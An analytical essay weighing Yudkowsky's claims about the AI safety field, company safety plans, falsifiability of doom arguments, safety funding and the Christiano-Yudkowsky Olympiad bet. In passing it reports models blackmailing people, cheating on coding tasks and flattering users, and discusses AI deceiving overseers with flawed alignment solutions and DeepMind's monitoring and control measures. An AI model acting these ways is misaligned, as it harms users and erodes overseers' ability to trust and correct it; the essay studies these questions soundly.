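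The graduate student also objected to the idea in point 39 that people who needed persuading are unlikely to do real alignment work. Nobody says you must have independently discovered the problem of climate change to help mitigate it, and the student couldn't think of any other research field with such a rule. The comparison works well for problems that are already known. An engineer can improve solar panels without having discovered the greenhouse effect, and someone can build better tools for reading neural networks without having foreseen the danger from AI.

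Yudkowsky would presumably say that climate researchers can use measurements to correct their mistakes, whereas alignment researchers have to foresee a failure that nobody will survive to measure. That difference is real, but it doesn't imply that someone who needed the danger pointed out to them will be bad at finding new difficulties once they start looking. They might be, but Yudkowsky offers no evidence beyond his low opinion of the work such people have produced.

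### How much silence would show

The absence of such a list from anyone else is evidence that nobody except Yudkowsky was capable of core alignment work, but its strength depends on how likely capable people were to stay silent. The likelihood ratio measures that strength by dividing the probability that nobody else would publish a list if nobody else was capable by the probability of the same silence if some people were. Silence was certain in the first case, whereas in the second, capable people might or might not have published.

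The figures below are illustrative. The last column is for someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Chance that the capable people all stay silent | Likelihood ratio for "nobody is capable" | Probability that nobody is capable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 | 59% |
| 10% | 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 | 91% |

Yudkowsky's argument works only if there was a low chance, something like 10 percent, that people who could have written the List would not have done so. If a core researcher is someone who would spontaneously write it from scratch, it would be surprising for such people to exist and not write it. Christiano, Hubinger and the graduate student imply that the chance was something like 70 percent or more, because they think capable people had other priorities and had published the ideas in other forms. The higher figure looks more realistic,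 because Yudkowsky himself put off writing the List for years.

The number of capable people matters too. If ten people were capable and each had an independent 70 percent chance of staying silent, all ten would stay silent only about 3 percent of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be about 35. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against a large pool of capable researchers than against a pool of two or three. But their decisions weren't independent. The student was waiting for someone better known to write a rebuttal, and if ten researchers all leave the gloomy overview to Yudkowsky because he is the obvious person to write it, their ten silences are little more evidence than one.

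All this assumes that the field was silent, which is false if ARC's report and the texts Hubinger named are close enough to the List. Even a ratio of 10 would only make it more likely that capable researchers are scarce. We would need a further calculation to find how much that scarcity raises the odds of doom.

### Catalogues since 2022

Other people have published catalogues of difficulties since the List. A "Compendium of problems with RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) appeared in January 2023. That April, a writer who had been citing the List to explain the danger published ten more basic reasons for worry, partly because the List was so long. Anwar and colleagues published *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* in 2024, and it appears in the bibliography *‘AI safety’ tag* on the writer Gwern's website.

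These documents differ in scope from the List. The compendium is about one training method and Anwar and colleagues' paper is about language models, while Yudkowsky means most of his points to apply to any AI powerful enough to kill everyone. They also came too late to show that anyone else could have written the List unprompted, and both the compendium and the ten reasons link to it. Yudkowsky can fairly say that they don't refute point 41.

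These texts do make it harder to say in 2026 that only Yudkowsky points out problems. They also fit the view that researchers write such catalogues when they see a use for them, although people who learned the difficulties from Yudkowsky could have written some of these texts.

Better evidence against point 41 would be important work that Yudkowsky recognises as someone else's. He had already acknowledged some in the 2021 group chat, when he made exceptions for a few researchers. A field with a few capable people, even if too few, is different from a field with only one, and more money or time could help it.

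## The argument that surviving worlds have a plan

In points 42 and 43, Yudkowsky turns from what other researchers can do to what humanity has done. He says surviving worlds have had a written, public plan for decades and have put much of their best talent into alignment. In his view, our world has done neither, so he concludes that it isn't one of them.

Yudkowsky can draw this conclusion only if he knows what surviving worlds look like, and nobody has observed a world that survived superhuman AI or one that was destroyed by it. He seems to infer what surviving worlds look like from the difficulty of the problem. If alignment is extremely hard and people get only one try, the worlds that succeed will mostly be ones that started early and put their best people on it. Someone who accepts his technical points could reasonably agree. But if alignment is only moderately hard, plenty of worlds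 might succeed with a late start and a patchy effort. A reader who is unsure how hard alignment is therefore can't infer much from the lack of a plan.

Christiano doubts that surviving worlds have this kind of plan. In disagreement 26 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he also doubts that Yudkowsky has an accurate idea of what successful plans look like in the real world, and he sees no reason to defer to him about it. He gives no examples of successful plans, but elsewhere in the post he mentions two of Yudkowsky's predictions about how science works that he considers wrong. Yudkowsky predicted that physicists were mistaken about the existence of the Higgs boson, and he expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two bad predictions don't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about plans, but they are a reason to check his idea of a successful plan against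 history.

### Dangers that people have handled before

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for precedents in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). A researcher spent about half an hour on each of some 20 cases and rated them on criteria such as how many years ahead people acted, how complex a prediction they relied on and how little feedback they had. None was a clear example of people addressing a severe and complex problem decades ahead without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on their efforts. No case scored higher than the group's existing benchmark, the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt before the Second World War to keep research on nuclear chain reactions from Germany.

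These quick ratings favour Christiano, since humanity has evidently got through many dangers without the kind of plan Yudkowsky describes. However, such a survey can only include dangers people survived, so it could never include one where the lack of a plan killed everyone. AI Impacts also found that even cases that at first seemed to offer very little feedback had offered enough to help people prepare. Switzerland's military planners, for example, could watch other countries' wars to see which equipment and tactics worked. This could mean that alignment researchers will get useful feedback too, or that AI is an unusual danger, in which case we can't learn much about surviving it from dangers that gave people more chances to correct themselves.

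Late action was enough to fix the year-2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. According to AI Impacts, the problem was easy to address even for people who started relatively shortly before the deadline. The repairs were simple and programmers understood what was wrong, so nobody needed a plan decades ahead. Yudkowsky could accept all this and say that alignment is a different sort of problem.

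Early research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is closer to what he has in mind. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria, but dropped the plan after another scientist raised concerns. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a voluntary moratorium on some kinds of experiment, which everyone observed. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines under which the research could resume.

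People sometimes cite the Asilomar Conference as a success for scientific foresight. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the institute wanted to check that story and see what it implied for AI. The resulting study, Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), found that scientists had acted before anyone was hurt but had dealt overwhelmingly with immediate risks from experiments that were already feasible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. The scientists had worked out their plan in about three years, starting when the danger first looked real.

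Asilomar can't show that three years is enough for a serious danger, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace also points out that safety rules might not have helped much in the worst case. If organisms escaped from a laboratory about once a month, and one escape could quickly devastate civilisation, halving the rate of escapes would give the world only about one more month. That supports Yudkowsky's argument that reducing accidents isn't enough when a single one is fatal.

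The best historical case for Yudkowsky comes from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scientists had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, since they couldn't set off a bomb to find out. So people have dealt with a danger that allowed no second try by thinking it through beforehand. But they did so in secret and within a few years, so the case supports careful analysis before an irreversible step more than it supports a public plan decades ahead. They also had a theory of nuclear reactions to calculate with, and nobody has a comparable theory of what goals a trained AI will have.

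Quantum-safe cryptography looks more like the public, early effort in point 43. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, and researchers held a conference on replacements in 2006, long before anyone could build such a machine. AI Impacts rated a later project to develop these replacements among its most promising cases. Experts can therefore start work on a danger before it arrives, but we don't yet know how much the early start will matter in this case.

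### A missing plan as a cause and as a sign

The lack of a plan could itself help cause a disaster. MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained how in a late 2022 post, written to make a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast. He argued that a plan requires a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and see what has to change when they learn something new. A company without a plan might, for instance, rely on human reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes while expecting the AI to outgrow those reviewers within a year, and never notice the conflict. Outsiders can look for this mechanism in a particular company without knowing anything about other worlds.

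Yudkowsky's conclusion in point 43 needs more than this, because he treats the missing plan as a sign of what kind of world we live in. To judge that sign, we need a set of similar cases in which we can count how often the sign and the outcome go together. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 70 percent of doomed worlds have no plan at this stage. Some would have one, since Yudkowsky expects many of the better-prepared worlds to die too. If only 10 percent of surviving worlds lack a plan, a missing plan is seven times more likely in a doomed world than in a surviving one, and is substantial evidence that we live in a doomed one. If 60 percent of surviving worlds lack a plan, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the missing plan is almost no evidence. The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky is largely about whether the figure for surviving worlds is nearer 10 or 60 percent. The historical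 cases suggest it isn't tiny, at least for dangers that are easier than AI.

If the lack of a plan causes mistakes, writing one helps, even at a late stage. But if the lack is a sign that humanity started too late and took the problem too lightly, a plan written in 2025 doesn't change the fact that nobody had one in 1995.

People can agree with Yudkowsky's description and still be hopeful. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that no secret elite team is coming to save the day and that "We're not on track." It is still optimistic, on the grounds that alignment is a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve.

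### What the AI companies have published

In 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment research, which Bensinger summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported OpenAI for having a plan and saying what it was, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Readers complained that MIRI hadn't shown the companies a draft first. One expected that both companies had done a good deal of strategic thinking, whether or not they had a clear document describing it. Bensinger offered to publicise any reply that proved MIRI wrong, and said people should count such a reply against MIRI.

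In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published a paper of more than a hundred pages that concentrates on misuse, in which a person uses an AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does harm its developers didn't intend. To counter misuse, they propose testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, restricting access to it if it does, and then trying to break their own safeguards.

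Their approach to misalignment has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals, using AI to help people judge outputs too complicated for them to judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. In case that fails, the developers also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they don't trust. Before relying on a system, they would make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. In 2025 they could still argue that models were unable to do severe harm, but they warned that this might soon stop being true. They were far from being able to argue that they understood a model well enough to know it was safe.

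Shah and colleagues also state the assumptions behind the plan and what follows from each, which is what Bensinger said a plan should do. They assume, for instance, that AI abilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. This lets them test their methods as models improve and leave much more powerful systems for later. They say a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if developers went in one step from chatbots to an AI that made all human work obsolete.

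Because DeepMind wrote its plan down, critics could attack it. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts planning mainly for gradual progress but also wants some plan for a sudden jump. As he sees it, DeepMind's plan for that case is to push an alarm button. He wants the company to decide in advance who can push it and what happens next, because there will be little time and a lot of pressure not to push it.

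The paper describes its research plan as "a roadmap rather than a solution" and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. DeepMind's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), describes the paper as a starting point for conversations with the rest of the industry. A commenter on *Google DeepMind*, the Alignment Forum post about the paper, was quite happy with the plan but thought safety at both DeepMind and Anthropic depended more on whether their leaders would agree to moderately costly measures.

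Shah and colleagues say their approach is most like one that Anthropic described in 2023, but with more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They say OpenAI's main aim was to automate alignment research, whereas they see automation as a way to speed that research up.

### The pessimists' reply

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no AI company has published a plan that is "more than a vague aspiration or gimmick", or one with enough technical rigour to withstand questioning. They don't expect the companies to have better plans in private, because they think companies are often bad at things that don't affect their profits much. They point out that banks employ security experts, yet in 2025 many still required hard-to-remember passwords of a kind that the official US guidelines had dropped in 2017.

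Their most specific objection is to having AI solve alignment. OpenAI's superalignment programme pursued this idea before it collapsed, and they think the idea is now central to Anthropic's strategy. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people couldn't tell its correct solutions from mistakes or traps. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, another critic says that companies with this plan are admitting the problem is too hard for them and counting on a method that nobody has ever used.

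Relying on AI to do the work is still a plan, and its quality depends a lot on whether people can check the results. Christiano argued in 2022 that in virtually every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is a good reason for hope when the AI makes honest mistakes, but a weaker one when the AI is trying to get a bad solution accepted, because people in most fields don't have to check work from someone cleverer who is trying to fool them. DeepMind proposes having models criticise each other to help with this, but its paper lists that approach among the problems that still need research.

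Some people outside MIRI also find the plans incomplete. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn asked what the plan was if powerful AI arrived soon, and Herd wrote in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that the responses convinced him the field needed better plans. He thought the responses included fairly complete plans for interpretability and for control, which means limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do. But he argued that these only support alignment and that someone still has to work out how to get all the way to an aligned AGI.

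### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a well-known scenario of AI disaster the year before, released *AI 2040*, a plan for governments also known as Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

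Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up Plan A as an arms control deal in which two countries would regulate the most advanced AI together, so that each could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was racing ahead. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit very rapid progress driven by automated AI research. Data centres that train the most advanced models would have to make their work public, including training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers could stay private.

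In the comments on *AI 2040*, a contributor to the plan said it wasn't the best plan they had seen, but was the best anyone had written up in so much detail. A much more pessimistic commenter, who put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if research carried on roughly as before, said it fell short. This commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. A defender of the plan replied that it included significant efforts to slow such discoveries. The pessimist answered that the plan lacked the strongest measure, penalties for sharing new findings, but admitted having only skimmed it.

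This objection is to a particular gap, unlike the complaint about vague aspirations, and people who disagree about the odds of doom can still argue about whether the gap is real and how to close it. Plan A also needs two governments to agree to it, and they hadn't when it came out. Its supporters can't put it into effect, so it is some way from the plan in point 42, which a whole world has and presumably follows.

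### What would count as a plan

Yudkowsky's side stated part of its standard before DeepMind's paper or Plan A appeared. In the 2022 challenge, Bensinger said a plan could have branches for different outcomes and could be vague about sensitive details. It only had to be much more concrete than building AGI and trusting the company to be especially careful once it had built it. DeepMind's paper and Plan A both easily meet that standard.

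*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), written in 2017 and published days before the List, sets out criteria for the organisation behind a plan. These include trustworthy leadership and the right mindset about alignment, so a company with an excellent written plan could still fail them. The commenter who doubted that DeepMind's leaders would accept costly measures was making this kind of criticism.

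Point 42 asks for something harder, a plan in which Yudkowsky can't immediately find a gaping hole. He said so in 2022, so he and Soares didn't invent a stricter test after the companies published their plans. But he didn't say which holes are fatal and which are ordinary unfinished work, so the test is difficult for anyone else to apply. In 2026, the claim that "there's no plan" is false if it means that nobody has written one down, but much more defensible if it means that no AI company has published a complete plan for aligning superintelligence. DeepMind's researchers don't claim to have one.

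A more usable test would be whether developers have specified in their plan what evidence would make them stop and who has the power to stop them. Mowshowitz's complaint about the alarm button is that DeepMind hasn't settled these questions for a sudden jump in ability. The company could fix that by deciding in advance and publishing its decisions. Readers wouldn't need to agree on how likely doom is to check whether it had done so.

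## Whether the arguments can be tested

Anyone can check whether a company has published a plan. It is less clear what evidence would show that Yudkowsky is wrong about the safety field as a whole, and some critics think that nothing would.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A fortune-teller's prediction that you will face a challenge this year is not falsifiable, because almost anything can pass for a challenge. The claim that something lives in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa is falsifiable, because we know what we would look for, but it is hard to test now because nobody can drill there yet.

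The claim that doom is nearly certain is more like the claim about Europa. If people built superhuman AI with present methods and stayed alive and in charge, either the claim's supporters were wrong or humanity was extremely lucky. But running this test could kill everyone, and if the supporters are right, nobody will be left to see the result. Arguments from the safety field's conduct should be easier to test, because safety researchers are already at work and publish much of what they do.

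### The Mechanize essay

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains no theory that anyone could test with data. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks that AI developers use to train models to do people's jobs. It would lose its business if governments stopped AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want them to. That is a good reason to check the founders' claims, though it doesn't make them wrong.

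They complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment has about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words of stories about an invented AI company, but almost no research on real models. They want Yudkowsky and Soares to make predictions about the systems that exist now, and don't expect them to produce a hostile superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems.

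In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of real case as evidence that AIs have alien drives, including models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all these things too, so the cases better fit a theory of human-like drives, and that such behaviour is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us little about its motives, because its developers repeatedly trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same of a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since they might conceivably be plotting to poison everyone. But the co-worker hasn't spent months being trained to seem generous. If training would make a model sound friendly whatever its motives, its friendliness isn't much evidence either way.

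Barnett and colleagues' complaints don't fit together very well. If cheating and flattery count against the theory of alien drives, the theory is testable. They could answer that it was testable until its supporters began reinterpreting it. In their account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get capable ones to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their views had always allowed for both. Barnett and colleagues call this closer to theology than to science.

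Much of the rest of the essay replies to the arguments for doom themselves. Evolution can shape an animal's motives only through its genes, whereas developers can adjust every number in a neural network directly, so Barnett and colleagues expect a closer match between what developers train for and what they get. They also expect a long period in which AIs have a middling level of power, like Microsoft, which is hard to switch off but can't take over the world. Developers could correct mistakes during that time.

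None of this is about points 37 to 43. The safety field could have been unproductive or doing excellent work whether or not Barnett and colleagues are right about evolution and gradual progress. But the suspicion that pessimists explain each new development only after it has happened also applies to those points.

One common defence of the book, however, is fair for an argument about future AI but doesn't exempt a claim about today's researchers from being checked against what they do. A reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until AI systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance. If a person can already work out how a model could deceive its trainers, they have cause to worry that a cleverer model will find the same strategy.

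### Predicting the end but not the middle

Matthew Barnett had made a similar complaint earlier, in a comment on MIRI's announcement of its communications strategy. He thought the chance of human extinction from AI was below 20 percent, whereas he understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 percent unless governments paused AI development. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before doom. He thought that anyone who understood the subject well enough to justify such confidence in doom should be able to predict something surprising that would happen before it.

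According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other people in the discussion gave examples where it holds. You can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you even if you can't predict its moves. Nobody can tell in which minute a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>, about one in a billion billion.

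Others replied that someone who can predict an outcome can usually predict some of the steps towards it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, and climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070. Barnett accepted that some endpoints are easy to predict, but only where people have strong evidence about them, as chemists do about how a reaction will settle. He thought the chess example assumed far too much, including that all the humans and all the AIs would face each other like two players in one game. The comparison with an atom has a similar limitation. Physicists know an atom's half-life because they have measured the decay of vast numbers of atoms like it, but nobody has seen a civilisation build superhuman AI.

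Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and describes his views as a less extreme version of MIRI's, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He argued that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival. If people who expect doom and people who don't would predict the same observations until it was too late, neither can refute the other, and it makes no sense to hold this against only one side. Kokotajlo did think it fair to ask whether particular people avoid bets and specific predictions, as fortune-tellers do. He thought MIRI did better on this than the average intellectual but worse than some others who work on AI risk.

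Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that falsifiability can be lopsided. If Jesus returns tomorrow, everyone who said he never would is refuted, but nobody is refuted if he doesn't. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still slight evidence against one, because people who expect it have to give some chance to it happening tomorrow. Randall also found that MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, mostly implied claims about what an AI can do, such as be charismatic. A chatbot without charisma wouldn't refute that claim, since a later one might have it.

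Kokotajlo is right that if both camps had given polite chatbots a 90 percent chance of existing by now, their existence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. But this doesn't explain where the pessimists got their confidence. As one commenter pointed out, people whose confidence in doom has grown must have seen something that was more likely if doom was coming. Events could then have gone differently and made them less confident, so their theory was testable all along. Someone else replied that people can also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does when finding a proof. That is true, but pessimists who became confident this way need to show others their reasoning.

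One commenter said they had become more pessimistic over time mostly because researchers kept giving invalid reasons for their beliefs, had visibly flawed hopes for alignment, and didn't seem to learn from what was wrong with their earlier approaches. This is a field-conduct argument, and the commenter drew two predictions from it. The first was that there would still be no clear theory of alignment. Anyone can check that, and it has held up, but most moderates would have predicted it too, so it doesn't favour near-certain doom by much. The second was that the field would continue to have consensus views that its reasoning didn't justify. To check that, the two sides would first have to agree on which reasoning is sound, which is what they are arguing about.

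### True claims that nobody could test

The researcher Vojta Kovařík, with the danger from AI in mind, looked for claims that we now know to be true but that people in some other situation could not have tested. In his best example, people live in an underground bunker and know nothing of the world outside. They see that things fall down, but no two objects in the bunker visibly pull on each other, so Newton's theory that all masses attract one another would seem strange and needlessly complicated to them. He also gave the example that eating lots of sweets is bad for you, at a time when nobody could get much sugar. A reader added that in about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have faded from view, and astronomers living then will have no way to learn that those galaxies exist.

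Kovařík was not fully satisfied with his own examples, and admitted that someone could have harvested sugar cane and fed a lot of it to a volunteer. The people in the bunker might also be able to run a test if they had good instruments. In 1798 the English scientist Henry Cavendish reported measuring the gravitational pull between lead balls indoors, using a very delicate balance. People can sometimes find a way to test a claim that looks untestable, so it's worth asking those who make such claims how hard they have tried to test them.

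Still, Kovařík's examples show that an untestable claim can be true. In reply, one reader suggested being suspicious of claims that someone holds with high confidence but nobody can test in practice. Kovařík agreed, adding that distrusting untestable claims is often a sensible defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking, but that many scientists take it too far and stop paying attention.

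The more confident a prediction is, the more support it needs. Someone in the bunker could reasonably have given Newton's theory a 5 percent chance, but anyone who gave it 99 percent would have been right only by luck. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 percent can admit that much of the case is untestable for now. Yudkowsky needs far stronger support for the 99.5 percent he gave a reporter. If the field's conduct is to provide some of that support, he has to be able to say what conduct would have lowered the figure.

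### Optimism, progress and disagreement

In points 37 to 39, Yudkowsky gives unflattering explanations of researchers' optimism, their apparent progress and their need for someone else to point out the danger. Any of these could be true of a particular researcher, and observations could count against all three. But a determined pessimist could explain away every one of those observations.

| Point | An observation that would count against it | A reply that lets nothing count |
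|---|---|---|
| 37: optimism comes from inexperience | Researchers stay hopeful after their own methods have failed badly | They haven't met the real difficulty, since nobody survives meeting it |
| 38: apparent progress is mostly noise | A safety method works in situations its designers didn't train for, and outsiders confirm this | It works only on weak models, and the outsiders can't recognise real progress either |
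| 39: people who needed persuading lack the right mindset | Someone who learned of the danger from Yudkowsky finds an important difficulty that he had missed | That difficulty isn't a central one |

Yudkowsky doesn't always give the replies in the last column. He has praised particular researchers, and in point 43 he describes conduct that would impress him. But he comes close to some of them. He told Hubinger, for example, that he had been looking for more central difficulties than the five Hubinger named. In point 38 of MIRI's copy of the List, he says the field has no "recognition function" for real progress, a claim that makes it easy to dismiss researchers' opinions of one another's results. And if, as he says in point 37, the first big failure kills everybody, no living researcher can ever have the experience that would make their optimism respectable.

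A pessimist who gives these replies every time breaks the rule that Yudkowsky relies on in point 37: your probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 90 percent and thinks the next few years of alignment research are equally likely to look good or bad. If bad research would raise their estimate to 95 percent, good research has to lower it to 85 percent. If good research left it at 90 percent, the average would be 92.5 percent, and they should have started there. So anyone who counts a failing field as evidence of doom must count a succeeding field as evidence against it. One result can shift their estimate more than the other only if they think it is less likely.

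MIRI has since published a shorter version of the List, which it last updated in May 2025. It leaves out the bright-eyed youngsters of point 37 and the claims about Yudkowsky's unique abilities in points 39 and 41, but it keeps most of point 38. In a new passage, Yudkowsky says that people trying to build AGI look for technical flaws less diligently than engineers double-check an ordinary bridge. That claim is much easier to test. An inspector with access to an AI company could count the people who look for flaws and find out how much time they get and whether anyone can overrule them, then ask the same about a bridge.

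### A billion dollars

Point 38 also contains something close to a prediction that a billion dollars for the safety field would produce "mostly noise". Since 2022, funders have begun to learn whether this is true.

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) of what thirteen funders will give in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, though this counts some money twice because funders give to one another.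 Governments contribute too. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs an alignment fund that has grown from £15 million to £27 million and has announced its first 60 grants.

The number of people has grown more slowly, at least up to 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 in 2025. Over the same period, non-technical work such as policy grew from about 100 people to 500.

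These figures don't provide a clean test. Most of the money dates from 2026, and a grant committed in August is unlikely to have produced much by December. Not all of it is for alignment, either. The OpenAI Foundation, second on Manifund's list, includes biological threats and AI's effects on young people in its programme. The totals also exclude the large amount that AI companies spend on safety research themselves.

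Barnett and colleagues think developers have already made AI a good deal safer. They write that language models became far more controllable and better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In their view, OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, watching for problems and fixing them in later versions, and didn't need any single solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky could accept all that and still say that nobody had made progress on the lethal problems, the ones he means in point 38. In the shorter version of the List, he writes that these problems don't show up in the same way when people try to make today's systems work, so nothing forces developers to solve them. By contrast, a chatbot that ignores instructions won't sell, so a company has reason to fix it even if the company never thinks about superintelligence.

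DeepMind's safety plan gives him some support, since its researchers admitted in 2025 that they were far from being able to argue that they understood a model well enough to know it was safe. But GPT-5 and DeepMind's plan came out before most of the new money arrived, so neither shows what that money has bought.

Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore still open. A few excellent results would be compatible with a large amount of wasted work, so to settle it we would need to know what share of the research is worthless. Both sides could first agree on judges and on what counts as noise, and the judges could then rate a random sample of the papers that the new money funded.

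Yudkowsky may soon leave a record of which safety work he thinks is not noise. He wrote in point 40 that funders couldn't tell good work from bad without his close supervision, which he didn't have the stamina to provide. Manifund now lists him and Soares among fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expected to give away about $45 million in its first round. The programme had published no results by 1 November 2026. If it publishes which projects each evaluator favoured, readers will be able to check in a few years how Yudkowsky's choices turned out.

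Another programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund, supports work on getting AI systems to accept correction. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, and has paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would have a little more hope in such prizes, though he had much bigger ones in mind.

### Christiano's offer and the Olympiad bet

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that if the previous 20 years had given Yudkowsky a lot of evidence for his intuitions, Yudkowsky should predict the future better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to make predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would show such an advantage, or to choose the questions himself, in which case he expected Yudkowsky to do slightly worse than him. If no questions could show one, Christiano thought people should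 doubt that Yudkowsky had learned so much from those 20 years. He also complained that Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because his predictions tend to come due only at some later stage of AI development.

The two men had already disagreed about something they could check. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano, a former contestant, set down the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16. They bet their credit as forecasters rather than money.

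In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had won gold. Each model solved every problem except the sixth and scored 35 points out of 42 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to a comment posted below the bet's terms, Christiano confirmed the result. He had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and neither model did.

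Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so he won log<sub>2</sub>(16/8), or 1 bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have won log<sub>2</sub>(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, since both had expected that outcome. One bit would lead a reader who had trusted the two equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano at first suggested that readers might shift their trust by that amount, but when a commenter called this far too strong, he agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much. Neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

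Before the 2025 contest, Christiano had reviewed his forecast on the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. In 2021 he first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week, after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field. Yudkowsky had also picked this question because it was where he disagreed with Christiano most, so it wasn't a random sample of Christiano's forecasts. But Christiano didn't think his bias was the main factor, because AI had also improved at mathematics faster than he expected.

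The medals were less informative than they might seem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A different set of problems could have made the bet a better test.

Yudkowsky's win refutes the idea that he never makes predictions people can check. It is also slight evidence that he judges the speed of AI progress at least as well as Christiano does. It is not evidence about whether safety researchers are productive, because the bet was about what AI systems would be able to do.

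The two men looked for a prediction that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a real risk as well, but they found none that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days". Yudkowsky named some things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but it was unclear how Yudkowsky could collect, since he would win only when doom was too close for the growth to happen first.

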